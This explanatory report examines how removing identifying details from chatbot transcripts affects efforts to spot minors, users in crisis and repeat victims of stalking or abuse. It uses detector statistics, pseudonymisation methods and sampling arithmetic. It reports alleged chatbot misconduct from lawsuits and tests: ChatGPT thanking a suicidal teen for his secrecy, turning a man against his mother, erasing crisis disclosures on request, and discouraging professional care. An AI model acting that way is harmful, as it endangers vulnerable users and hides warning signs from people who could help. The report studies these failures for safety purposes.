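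US rules vary by state. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires extra protections for users the operator knows are minors, including break reminders at least every three hours. The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, requires parental consent before a service collects data from children under 13, but it applies to services not aimed at children only if the company actually knows a user is under 13.

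Rules that apply only when a company knows a user is a child can reward it for not finding out. A service that never estimates ages, and removes them from the transcripts its staff read, may have fewer duties than one that checks. OpenAI's age-prediction system at least makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know.

### The case for checking, and the case against

Child-safety groups make a strong practical argument that protections for children, who already use these products in huge numbers, are useless if they don't switch on. Fowler argues that OpenAI must either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving anyone access. Parents can't make up for slow identification, since they have to know about the controls, link the accounts and keep them linked. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* supports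 separate versions for minors in principle, but warns, based on experience with social media, that parental controls don't help most families.

Privacy advocates reply that finding the children means profiling everyone. In the example above, the company would analyse the habits of 900 million adults to find 100 million minors, then ask any adults it mistook for minors for a selfie or a passport. TechRadar quotes a user who called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies." Proton, which sells a rival assistant, argues that the system could make it normal to hand over personal data in order to use a chatbot. People may also stop asking about an illness or an abusive partner if they think a program is studying their chats for clues about them, and some of them are the people safety teams most want to help.

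OpenAI can only partly defend age prediction by saying that it already holds the chats and their times, and so collects little new data. Using old data to reach a new conclusion about someone is also an intrusion, and European regulators' draft on anonymisation treats this kind of inference as a sign that data is still personal. Users can avoid the prediction by verifying their age, where verification is available to them, but in practice this means showing their face or a document.

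The privacy advocates don't have a complete answer either. If a company doesn't check at all, it has to rely on a birth year that any child can make up. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's help site described Persona as passing back only a yes or no, whereas the current help page mentions a date of birth or an age estimate. An "over 18" proof would avoid sharing either one, and OpenAI has no obvious need for the exact date.

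Josh Golin, who runs the child-advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that safety by default works better than tools that parents have to find. He was talking about settings such as time limits, but the idea could extend to whole accounts. If every new account started in the protective version, nobody would have to guess who was a child, and only adults who wanted fewer restrictions would have to prove their age. Children would be protected from the start instead of from the fourteenth day, unless they used an adult's proof of age.

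Under a protective default, adults might be refused frank answers about sex, violence or dieting until they proved their age. OpenAI has repeatedly said that it wants to treat adults like adults. TechRadar gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks for a wine pairing, is told they are too young to drink, and gives up on ChatGPT. A protective default also doesn't help with measures that require knowing that a particular user is a child, such as contacting a parent. For ordinary content restrictions, though, it looks like a better tradeoff than predicting everyone's age, especially once digital proofs of age are widely available.

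### Would one age label be enough?

Before scrubbing a transcript, a company could label it with the account's predicted age group ("13 to 17", "adult" or "unknown") instead of deriving the label from the text.

Such a label would restore much of the context a reviewer needs to judge the chatbot's answers. A reviewer who saw "13 to 17" beside the request for gift ideas for a boyfriend turning 33 would notice the problem at once. The label would help less with the girl recovering from anorexia, because it would reveal her youth but not her illness.

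For counting, the label works if the company knows its error rates. Take the earlier example, with 12% of minors and 5% of adults in the wrong group, and suppose that 6% of minors and 1% of adults write about harassment. The group labelled "13 to 17" contains 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so the harassment rate in it would be:

(88 × 6% + 45 × 1%) / 133 = 4.3%

A report based on the labels would understate the problem among teenagers by more than a quarter. In the group labelled "adult", with 12 million minors and 855 million adults, the rate would be about 1.07%. An analyst who knew both error rates could work backwards from 4.3% and 1.07% to the true figures. Without them, the analyst couldn't tell that the figure for teenagers was too low, which is another reason for OpenAI to publish the error rates, as Torney asked. The correction also assumes that the errors are unrelated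 to harassment. If harassed teenagers often open new accounts to get away from someone, as Leah may have done, the system will miss them more often than other teenagers and the corrected figure will still be too low.

A false "adult" label could do more harm than no label. A reviewer who reads about a mother taking the phone away at ten o'clock would normally suspect that the writer is young, but might dismiss the thought if the record said "adult" at the top. The record should therefore show whether the label came from a stated age, a prediction or a verified document. Accounts less than two weeks old should be labeled "unknown" unless there is better evidence, because OpenAI says a prediction can take that long. Leah's chats from her first two weeks would then not mislead reviewers about her age, though a label added later could still be wrong.

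Like a rewritten message that still sounds like a child's, the label adds little privacy risk if the rest of the transcript is vague. But even if no single record identified a child, a collection of chats labelled as children's, many of them about loneliness or abuse, would attract people who want to learn how to manipulate children. A company would therefore have to guard it more carefully than an unlabelled collection.

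The width of the age bands also matters. The Youth AI Safety Institute compared accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, and detected no meaningful difference in what ChatGPT said to them. A reviewer could not spot this failure if both groups were labelled "13 to 17". A California law that takes effect in January 2027 uses narrower bands. It requires operating systems to tell apps whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult, based on the age entered when someone sets up the device. These bands would show reviewers more, including users under 13, who have to lie to get into ChatGPT because its terms exclude them. But each extra boundary is another place where a prediction can go wrong, and one person is easier to find in a smaller group.

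Even a perfect label for children's accounts would not help two of the three groups at risk. People in crisis and people whose former partners keep finding their new numbers may be 15 or 50.

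## Recognising a person in crisis

Some people in crisis say so outright. The end of Leah's message, "I don't want to be here any more," is alarming whoever wrote it, and software that masks names leaves it intact. Other people never write anything so direct, and the only warning is a change in what they write about. Suppose that one user sends these three messages over six weeks:

> Help me write a nice text saying I'm leaving the football team.

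> How do I find a good home for a dog? He's old but very gentle.

> What's the best way to pay back everyone I owe money to?

A user might mention in separate chats that they are leaving a team, giving up a pet and settling debts. None of these messages contains a detail that removal software would mask, and none would worry a reviewer on its own. Together, they suggest that the user may be moving abroad or may be preparing to die. If a company removes the link between the chats, every word remains, but nobody can connect the messages and ask which explanation is right.

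In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a checklist of ten warning signs of suicide to create fictional users for testing chatbots. A person can express some of these signs, such as hopelessness or feeling trapped, in one sentence. Withdrawal and mood changes are harder to recognise because the reader has to know what the person was like before.

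OpenAI writes that a single message may seem harmless, while a pattern within a long conversation or across several suggests something more concerning. In another post, it gives the example of someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. The second chat may look ordinary, and OpenAI said it was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately in such cases.

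### How well detectors read one message

In tests, detectors do very well on open statements of crisis. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health*, tested a filter built by the health technology company Verily on 1,800 messages generated by language models. Half described a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, abuse or an eating disorder. The filter found 891 of these 900, a recall of 99%, and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 900 (0.8%).

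The test was fairly easy. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger directly, and the harmless messages were about topics like appointments, insurance and test results. A filter can score well on this test without being able to tell despair from grief, dark humour or a song lyric.

The researchers also tried 794 messages written by people, from a dataset on suicide and self-harm. Recall barely changed, but the false-alarm rate rose to 14%, probably because more of the harmless messages resembled dangerous ones. Two general-purpose safety filters took the same tests:

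| Filter | Recall, generated messages | False alarms, generated messages | Recall, human-written messages | False alarms, human-written messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99% | 0.8% | 98% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 42% | 0.1% | 88% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 76% | 24% | 91% | 11% |

The two general filters don't cover every kind of crisis in the generated set, which partly explains their lower recall there. On the human-written messages, the differences in false alarms were not statistically significant. Eight of the paper's nine authors, including both clinicians who labelled the generated messages, work for Verily and own shares in it.

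Even a recall of 99% shows only that the filter agrees with two clinicians about how a message reads, not that it finds 99% of people in danger. Generated messages have no human writer whose condition anyone could check. Nelson and colleagues also cite evidence that clinicians detect psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance.

The filter judged each message alone, and according to the paper, safety filters fail more often in longer conversations. Liao's team tested longer conversations by simulating 960 chats, each 20 turns long, between invented users and deployed chatbots. Some users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, while others were already planning. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply matched the seriousness of what the user had disclosed.

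The newer general chatbots showed fewer harmful behaviours than the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, which averaged 15.1 per conversation. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 1.4, but each still did something harmful in nearly half of its conversations. Harmful behaviours included discouraging professional care and treating the danger as minor.

The study's separate score for recognising risk is lenient. A chatbot that recognised the danger in only 3 of 20 risky messages could still count as having "partially recognised" it. The researchers also ran the thinking and planning stages as separate conversations, so the study can't show whether a chatbot would notice the same person moving from thinking to planning over several weeks.

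### Why most alarms are false

A detector's precision depends heavily on the share of users in crisis. OpenAI's most recent estimate appears to be the one released with its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). According to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning, or 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users at the time. Among a billion users, the same share would be 1.5 million.

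Suppose that a detector judges each user once a week, finds 90% of those in crisis, and raises a false alarm for 1% of everyone else. Out of every million users:

- 1,500 are in crisis, and the detector finds 1,350 of them.
- 998,500 are not in crisis, and the detector flags 9,985 of them.

The detector raises 11,335 alarms, and 1,350 are right. Its precision is 12%, even though both of its error rates sound low.

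About 16% of the Verily filter's alarms would be real cases at its error rates on the generated messages, and about 1% at its error rates on the human-written messages.

False alarms affect more users if the detector classifies individual messages instead of users. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

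With a billion users, the hypothetical detector would raise about 11 million alarms a week. If each alarm took two minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 9,400 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

The 0.15% estimate counts only explicit indicators, so it leaves out people who only hint. Nobody could read 800 million people's chats, so the figure presumably comes from software, which also makes mistakes. Someone who counted the hypothetical detector's alarms without correcting for its errors would conclude that 1.1% of users were in crisis, more than seven times the true share.

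### What a second alarm adds

If a company can connect a user's chats, it can wait for a second alarm before acting. An alarm is 90 times as likely for a user in crisis (90%) as for anyone else (1%), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a crisis by 90:

- Before any alarm, the odds are about 1 to 666, or 0.15%.
- After one alarm, they are 90 to 666, or 12%.
- After two alarms, they are 8,100 to 666, or 92%.

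In an unlinked collection, two alarms from one person would look like alarms from two people, each with a 12% chance of being in crisis. This is the best statistical argument for keeping conversations linked.

Waiting for a second alarm would also lower overall recall from 90% to 81%, because the detector finds only 90% of the true cases it flagged the first time. The company would miss another 135 people in every million users, and those it did find would have to wait.

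The bigger problem is that in practice a detector's errors are correlated. A novelist writing about a suicidal character will trigger the detector in chapter 3 and again in chapter 4, for the same reason. A crisis-line volunteer, a student writing a thesis on suicide prevention, or a widow who often talks about how her husband died may also trigger it repeatedly. For these users, the second alarm adds almost no evidence of a crisis.

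The damage depends on how many false alarms come from people like this. The table shows results for a fixed overall false-alarm rate of 1% and an assumed 90% chance that the detector still finds a real case each time.

| Share of false alarms from users who trigger the detector every time | Chance that a user with two alarms is in crisis |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| A tenth | 53% |
| Half | 19% |
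| All | 11% |

Even a few persistent false alarms remove much of the benefit. A company could measure this effect by checking a sample of users with two alarms, but only if it has kept the link between each user's chats.

A detector's misses aren't independent across one person's chats. If they were, a detector with a 90% chance of recognising a person in crisis in each of four chats would miss that person in all four only once in 10,000 times. But someone who only ever hints at the crisis could go unnoticed in every chat.

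People in crisis disguise requests as fiction or schoolwork, so a company can't solve the problem by ignoring anything that looks like either. In a test by Common Sense Media, one invented teenager asked ChatGPT directly for help with hurting herself. When it redirected her, she asked again, saying it was for a "school project".

### Comparing people with their own past

Comparing each user with their own earlier chats is a more promising way to tell the novelist from someone in crisis. The novelist may trigger several alarms a week for a year, with little change. If someone goes from none to five in a month, that change is a better reason for concern than the total number of alarms.

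Recognising a person in crisis requires knowing which conversations belong to the same user and at least roughly what order they happened in, but not the user's name. A stand-in such as "User 4471", with chats labelled by week, would be enough. Exact times would help with some signs, such as a user who starts writing at 3 a.m. every night, but would also make the record easier to trace.

The method would fail people who have been suicidal for years, because their chats may look as steady as the novelist's. It also can't work for someone whose first chat already shows a crisis. A sensible detector would therefore treat a worsening pattern as an extra reason to act and would not dismiss an explicit statement because the user had made similar ones before.

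OpenAI has tested a feature it calls safety summaries, which are apparently notes on earlier warning signs. Its work on risks that emerge over time covers self-harm and harm to others. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This suggests the feature doesn't annoy ordinary users, but it doesn't show how many crises the feature catches.

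### Four weeks with the same chatbot

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that both a chatbot and its users changed over time. The study analysed 386 conversations between 110 people and a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The participants talked to it weekly for four weeks, and it remembered earlier sessions.

The researchers used a language model to sort each user message into one of five types, including distress about outside events, inner distress and requests for help. The model also sorted the chatbot's replies into seven types, such as advice, emotional validation and follow-up questions. The researchers then estimated how likely each type of reply was to follow each type of message.

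Over the four weeks, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When users expressed inner distress, it increasingly set boundaries or referred them to outside help. Referral can be the right response, but a chatbot that stops asking questions no longer finds out whether someone is getting worse. In a more tentative comparison, it asked fewer questions of people who had scored high for depression, anxiety and loneliness before the study.

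The finding about questions is fairly reliable. In a check against human labels, the labelling model found 80% of the follow-up questions, and 80% of those it flagged were correct. It found only about a third of the replies that pushed back, set boundaries or referred users elsewhere, so the study underestimates how common those were.

When a chatbot asks a user questions, the answers become evidence for anyone who reads the transcript later. If a user writes "I can't do this any more" and the chatbot asks what "this" means, the answer may show that the user is talking about an exam. If it doesn't ask, a reviewer has to guess, whether or not anyone has removed identifying details from the text. Constantin describes a decline in such questions in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens. Before the August 2026 launch, nearly all replies to serious crisis messages contained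 a question, but afterwards only 13% did.

The four-week study normally gave its labelling model up to four earlier turns, and increasing this to 8, 12 or 16 made little difference. Recognising that someone is distressed now may therefore need only a little context, but recognising that the distress is new, or worse than last month's, needs a longer history.

### Delusions that grow over many chats

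A delusion can also build up too slowly for any early message to reveal it. Someone might first ask whether seeing the same number everywhere means anything, then whether a radio presenter could be using a code, and finally how to answer the messages the presenter is sending them. The last question is alarming on its own, but the belief may have been growing stronger for weeks since the first, which showed only ordinary curiosity.

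Chu and colleagues cite clinical reports of people with AI-associated delusions who needed psychiatric hospital care, and research showing that repeated validation strengthens beliefs even after evidence has disproved them. A reviewer may find a single reply polite and harmless unless they can see from the full record that it is the fiftieth agreement in a row.

Even when a company keeps the account intact, the chatbot can lose this history. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to be joking and asked it to forget the conversation. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, although it also recommended speaking to an adult. If the tester had been a real teenager, a later chat would have started without the most important warning signs.

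### What the Raine lawsuit alleges

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, the lawsuit alleges that he told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his suicide attempts, and that ChatGPT thanked him for trusting it.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. It also alleges that the flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

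If the family's figures are right, the rise in flags was a much clearer sign of crisis than any single flag. A novelist could also collect 377 flags, but a jump from three a week to 20 would be harder to explain as fiction writing.

But according to the complaint, OpenAI already had this information, because the chats belonged to one account and the software had flagged them as they happened. Keeping conversations linked makes such a pattern visible, but the company still has to look for it and act on it.

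### Linked accounts that produced no alert

Common Sense Media's October 2026 test shows more directly that knowing who a user is doesn't guarantee a response. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's and promises to notify them of certain high-risk situations. When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, the Youth AI Safety Institute noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how long these alerts took or how often they failed.

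The institute's testers opened more than a dozen free accounts, each with a teenager's age and a link to a parent's account. They posed as four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one harmed herself, and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures.

No parent account received an alert, although OpenAI's target is to send one within an hour. De-identification can't have caused this failure, because the system had the account, the stated age, the link to a parent and the original words.

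Four alerts did arrive during the institute's wider tests, all on accounts that had discussed sensitive topics for weeks:

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age on the account | 13 | 13 |
| Messages sent | 990 | 450 |
| Messages that psychiatrists had judged to need crisis help | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis message | Within an hour of testing on that topic |

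None of the alerts sent after the launch gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI didn't send another when the testers kept writing about the same dangers.

Fried reports that OpenAI replied that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. OpenAI told the institute that linking takes about three hours, and has since added this to a help page. The institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler adds that the testers saw failures well after three hours.

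The reply weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. The institute hasn't said how many of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and two failures would be much weaker evidence than ten. Even so, a parent who links an account because they are already worried would expect it to work right away.

The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history and not on the severity of what a teenager says. That is possible, but alerts may instead be rare on every account. The two long-running accounts sent 792 messages that needed crisis help and produced four alerts, or one for every 198 messages. If every such message had the same chance of triggering an alert, testers who sent 30 from each of 12 new accounts would have about a 16% chance of getting no alerts. Using only the figures from after the launch, the chance would be about 6%.

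Other differences between the accounts could matter too. The new accounts were free, while the alerts shown in the report came from a paid one. Testers also used each long-running account to act out many conditions over several weeks, and few real teenagers would write about all of them.

If the institute is right about history, OpenAI may be waiting for something like a second warning sign before messaging parents. Fewer parents would be frightened by a message about a child's short story, but this would fail a teenager who discloses a crisis for the first time after months of using ChatGPT for homework. Leah has written about Callum four times, but "I don't want to be here any more" may be her first sign of a crisis.

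Companies have good reasons to be cautious about telling parents. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have put her in more danger. But a company can respond to an explicit statement in other ways while it gathers more evidence.

AI mental health apps for teenagers act faster. The institute found that they phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a first explicit disclosure. Their task is easier because a larger share of their users is likely to be in crisis. If 5% were, 83% of the users flagged by a single alarm from the hypothetical detector, with 90% recall and 1% false alarms, would be in crisis, compared with 12% on ChatGPT.

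The institute also tested whether ChatGPT's own replies offered a crisis resource when one was needed. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health messages needed such a resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT offered one in 77% of these cases before the launch and 74% afterwards. For suicide and self-harm, the rate was 88% both times. For depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%.

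It made the opposite mistake with messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), providing a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies when none of the messages needed one. Teenagers who keep getting such referrals may stop reading them. But ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers in crisis to speak to a trusted adult, rising from 87% of replies before the launch to 94% after. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of tests, so teen mode isn't necessarily responsible for any of these differences.

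OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed that ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to users under 18 during this period. Both findings could be true, because the institute repeated the same messages, while OpenAI's total also depends on what teenagers wrote about. Some of the extra hotline resources may also have gone to users who didn't need them. To show that ChatGPT now recognises more teenagers in crisis, OpenAI would have to publish an estimate of how many it misses.

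## Recognising people who are targeted repeatedly

The victim of a stalker, an abuser or a fraudster may write quite calmly, and the warning sign is that somebody else keeps coming back. Suppose that one user asks a chatbot these questions over four months:

> How do I stop a shared photo album from showing where I took the pictures?

> Can I pay to have the locks changed if I rent?

> Is it against the law for someone to sit in a parked car outside my work?

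Each question has a practical answer, but together the questions suggest that someone is following the writer and knows where she lives and works.

Questions from fraud victims can look just as ordinary. A man might ask in March how to report a fake investment site that took his savings, and in June how firms that recover lost money usually charge. Criminals often target the same victims again, sometimes by posing as recovery firms, so the June question is worrying mainly because of the one in March.

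In grooming, the order of events matters too. A child might mention an older friend from a game, then mention a gift card from him, then ask about buses to his town. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) describes how groomers build trust before they persuade a child to do something dangerous offline. It also reports that most detection research has judged only completed chats, which is too late to prevent harm. A chatbot company's task is harder because its logs usually contain only what the child says about the groomer.

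### Victims who write in, and victims others write about

Leah uses the chatbot herself, so a reviewer could see her history from her linked chats without knowing her name. Other victims never use it. Suppose that Callum and four friends each ask a chatbot for a cruel poem about Leah. Linking each boy's own chats would show five users with one nasty request apiece. Only Leah's name and school connect the requests, and removal software would mask both:

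> Write a funny poem about [PERSON] at [SCHOOL] and why nobody sits with her.

Masking names usually did little harm in hospital notes, but here the name is the main evidence.

In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a San Francisco lawsuit, a woman alleges that her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used ChatGPT to produce dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her and harassed her with them. The complaint says that OpenAI's software flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated it. OpenAI restored the account within two days, although his chats allegedly named people he was stalking and one was titled "Violence list expansion". According to the complaint, the company warned none of those people. The woman reported him that November, and alleges that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing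 to restrict his account.

The woman hasn't seen his chat logs. Her allegations are based on the reports he sent her, his descriptions of his chats, his behaviour, and emails to and from OpenAI that he copied to her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May.

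OpenAI had the original text, so de-identification can't explain the failure the complaint describes. But a scrubbed copy would have made it harder to help the user's ex-girlfriend. If his chats stayed linked, a reviewer could still have seen a man repeatedly scoring his ex-girlfriend's character. However, nobody could have searched that copy for her name when she reported him, and a reviewer who found a threat before then wouldn't have known whom to warn.

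Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report a similar claim in a lawsuit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The suit alleges that over months of conversations ChatGPT turned a man against his mother, who had never used it and had "no ability to protect herself from a danger she could not see".

A company could keep the connection by replacing each person's name with a code that stays the same across all users' chats. Five requests for poems about "Person 88213" would then stand out. This is much harder than labelling users, because every account has an ID, while a name in a chat may be a nickname, misspelled or shared by thousands of people. To tell people apart, the company would have to keep an index of everyone mentioned in chats, with details such as surnames and schools. Many of them would never have used the chatbot or agreed to its terms. A simple count of mentions would also put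 footballers and politicians at the top of the list.

### How well repetition predicts harm

In the Scottish Government's *Scottish Crime and Justice Survey 2024/25*, 0.9% of adults were victims of two or more violent incidents in a year, and they suffered 62% of all violent crime. The 0.2% with five or more incidents suffered 27%. These shares are uncertain because one respondent accounted for 15% of the estimated violence.

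Calls to crisis lines are even more concentrated. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) analysed 411,725 calls to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline. It found that 3% of callers made 60% of the calls, or about 95 each over 18 months, compared with fewer than two for everyone else. Callers who raised domestic violence, child protection, crime or suicidal thoughts were more likely to be among the 3%. The researchers could see this pattern only because Lifeline had replaced each phone number with an encrypted version that stayed the same from call to call.

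Counting each contact as a different person also inflates the totals. In *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, 2,345 high-risk calls to a Chinese hotline came from 2,000 people, so using the number of calls as the number of people would have given a figure 17% too high.

It is less clear that frequent contact predicts harm. *The association between reattempted suicide and incoming calls* cites an earlier finding that patients who phoned a French follow-up service were more likely to attempt suicide again. But Pirkis and colleagues reviewed older helpline studies and mostly found no relationship between suicidal thoughts and how often people called. Many of those studies were small and counted anyone who called twice as a frequent caller.

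The evidence on partner abuse is stronger. Barnham, Barnes and Sherman (2017), in *Targeting Escalation of Intimate Partner Violence*, followed 52,296 suspected abusers for two years after their first incident in the Thames Valley Police records. The chance of another crime was 26% after the first and 53% by around the fifth. The average gap between incidents shrank from 164 days between the first and second to 55 days between the eighth and ninth, but severity didn't rise.

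The gaps may shrink because the later figures come only from people who offended often throughout, rather than because abusers speed up. Nine incidents fit into two years only if the average gap is 91 days or less. The reason hardly matters for a detector, since a fifth report predicts another better than a first report does in either case. The figures are grouped by perpetrator, however, so some of the later victims may have been new partners.

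Bland and Ariel, in *Targeting Escalation in Reported Domestic Abuse*, found that 76% of victim-offender pairs in 36,000 records from Suffolk had no repeat call to the police. One mention of an abusive partner is therefore weak evidence of repeated abuse. But people don't report most domestic abuse, so some pairs with one call will have had many incidents.

Criminal history seems to help identify domestic abuse cases that lead to repeat attacks. The London School of Economics' Centre for Economic Performance examined 16,203 cases, with 1,917 repeat attacks. DASH, a standard police questionnaire, had rated the attacker as high risk in 215 of these, or 11%. Machine-learning models that used criminal histories identified up to 1,234, or 64%. The models also differed from the questionnaire in method, so history may not explain the whole improvement, and these figures don't show how many people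 the models flagged wrongly.

First conversations give little warning of who will return. Xu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling*, studied 26,910 users of Open Up, a text counselling service for young people in Hong Kong. About 34.5% came back within a year. Their first sessions were only slightly more alarming than those of people who never returned:

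| First session | Users who returned | Users who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rated as a suicide crisis | 2.96% | 1.99% |
| Mentioned bullying | 5.75% | 4.43% |
| Mentioned abuse or sexual assault | 7.28% | 6.67% |

The difference for abuse was not statistically significant. If Open Up had used a crisis rating in the first session to predict who would return, 44% of the users it flagged would have come back, not much more than the 34.5% it would get by picking users at random. It would have flagged 3% of the users who returned. A company that sees only single chats would probably have the same trouble identifying repeat targets, although coming back to a counsellor isn't the same as being targeted repeatedly.

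### Three ways to connect one person's records

Police can lose track of people who are targeted repeatedly, even when they know the victims' names. Phoenix (2023), in *Improving Police Data Collection to Measure Repeat Demand*, read 325 domestic abuse case files from one English force. Officers had spelled names differently from one report to the next. The force's incident reports were tied to addresses, not people, so a victim who moved to escape an abuser could look like a new case. Phoenix recommends giving each person a number that doesn't depend on their name or other details. A chatbot company already has a similar identifier, the account ID, and can choose how much of the link between an account's chats to preserve.

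**A stable pseudonym** is a code that replaces an account ID and stays the same across chats, so Leah's four chats can still be linked. A company can create it by putting the ID and a secret key through a hash function, which produces a code that is very hard to reverse. If the chats also keep their order and rough dates, a researcher can see that Callum stopped for two months and then started again.

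The secret key is essential because without it, someone could work out Leah's phone number from its hash. UK mobile numbers consist of 07 and nine more digits, so there are at most a billion, and an ordinary computer could hash them all to find a match. The EDPB treats data with easily reversed pseudonyms as obviously not anonymous. Even with a well-protected key, anyone who recognises Leah in one chat can find her other chats.

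A pseudonym also changes when the identifier behind it changes. Open Up made its codes from internet addresses when people used its website, and from phone numbers or social media accounts when they used other channels. Internet addresses change, so someone who wrote from home, school and a café could look like three people. This may partly explain why only 39% of the 70 most persistent users came through the website, compared with 85% of those who returned briefly. Repeat targets are especially likely to be split across several pseudonyms, because many change their numbers and accounts to escape the people targeting them.

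**A pseudonym that changes for each study** limits how much anyone can piece together about a user. The company adds the study's name to the input of the hash function, so Leah might be "4471" in a study of bullying and "9026" in a study of sleep. Each research team can follow her within its own data but can't match her code to the other team's. Someone with both datasets could still match her if the same chat appeared in both. Anyone with the company's key and her account ID could also work out both codes.

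If studies cover different periods, slow patterns disappear. Barnham and colleagues found an average of 164 days between the first and second incidents. If a company changed its codes every 90 days, two incidents that far apart would never share a code. With a new code each year, they would share one about 55% of the time.

Even short records can identify someone. The EDPB describes an app that removes direct identifiers from location data but groups each user's movements into 24-hour tracks. If the tracks show one user in the same residential building every weekday night and the same commercial building every working day, anyone can infer where that user lives and works.

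**Matching encoded identifiers** can connect records held by different organisations. Leah might write to a chatbot, text a helpline and tell a school counsellor, so each would know of only one worrying contact. The organisations can find people they have in common by putting the same detail, such as an email address, through a hash function with a shared key and comparing only the codes. They often leave the comparison to a third party that doesn't have the key.

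An ordinary hash changes completely if one letter is different. Some systems therefore split names into pairs of letters and encode each pair separately. "Callum" becomes *ca, al, ll, lu, um* and "Calum" becomes *ca, al, lu, um*. Four pairs match, so the software can treat them as probably the same name. This would help with the misspellings that Phoenix found, but it also makes the encoding easier to break, because an attacker can compare the most frequent patterns with a list of the most common names.

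Anyone with the shared key can also encode Leah's email address and check whether it appears in the helpline's list. A match alone is sensitive because it reveals that she contacted the helpline. Under the EDPB draft, linked data has to go through the three anonymity tests again.

### How random sampling breaks up a history

Researchers often study a random sample of conversations, which can break up a person's history even if every chat has a stable pseudonym. Suppose that someone has *n* relevant conversations and each has a chance *p* of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least two of them is 1 minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

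1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

For five conversations and a 1% sample:

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.00098, or about 0.1%

The table compares this with a sample of users, in which the company picks accounts at random and keeps all their conversations.

| Sample | None of the five | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of conversations | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% of conversations | 59.0% | 32.8% | 8.1% |
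| 1% of users | 99% | 0% | 1% (all five) |
| 10% of users | 90% | 0% | 10% (all five) |

If 100,000 people each had five such conversations, a 1% sample of conversations would include about 5,000 of theirs, from about 4,900 people. Only about 98 people would appear more than once. An analyst who had the pseudonyms but forgot about the sampling would conclude that hardly anyone was targeted repeatedly. Without the pseudonyms, the conversations would seem to come from 5,000 different people with one problem each.

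Sampling hides people with a few serious contacts more than people with many. Lifeline's frequent callers made an average of 95 calls. Someone with that many conversations would have about a 25% chance of appearing at least twice in a 1% sample. For Leah, who had four conversations, the chance is 0.06%.

Sampling users avoids this problem without increasing the expected number of chats, but it increases the privacy risk because the sample then contains complete histories. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) takes the more private approach, with a separate random sample for each outside study.

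### Measuring what linkage adds

None of these studies tested how well a detector finds repeat targets in chatbot logs with and without linkage. The helpline researchers described who came back, but they didn't remove the links and count how many of those people a detector would then miss. The police studies used records that identified suspects, and often victims, from the start.

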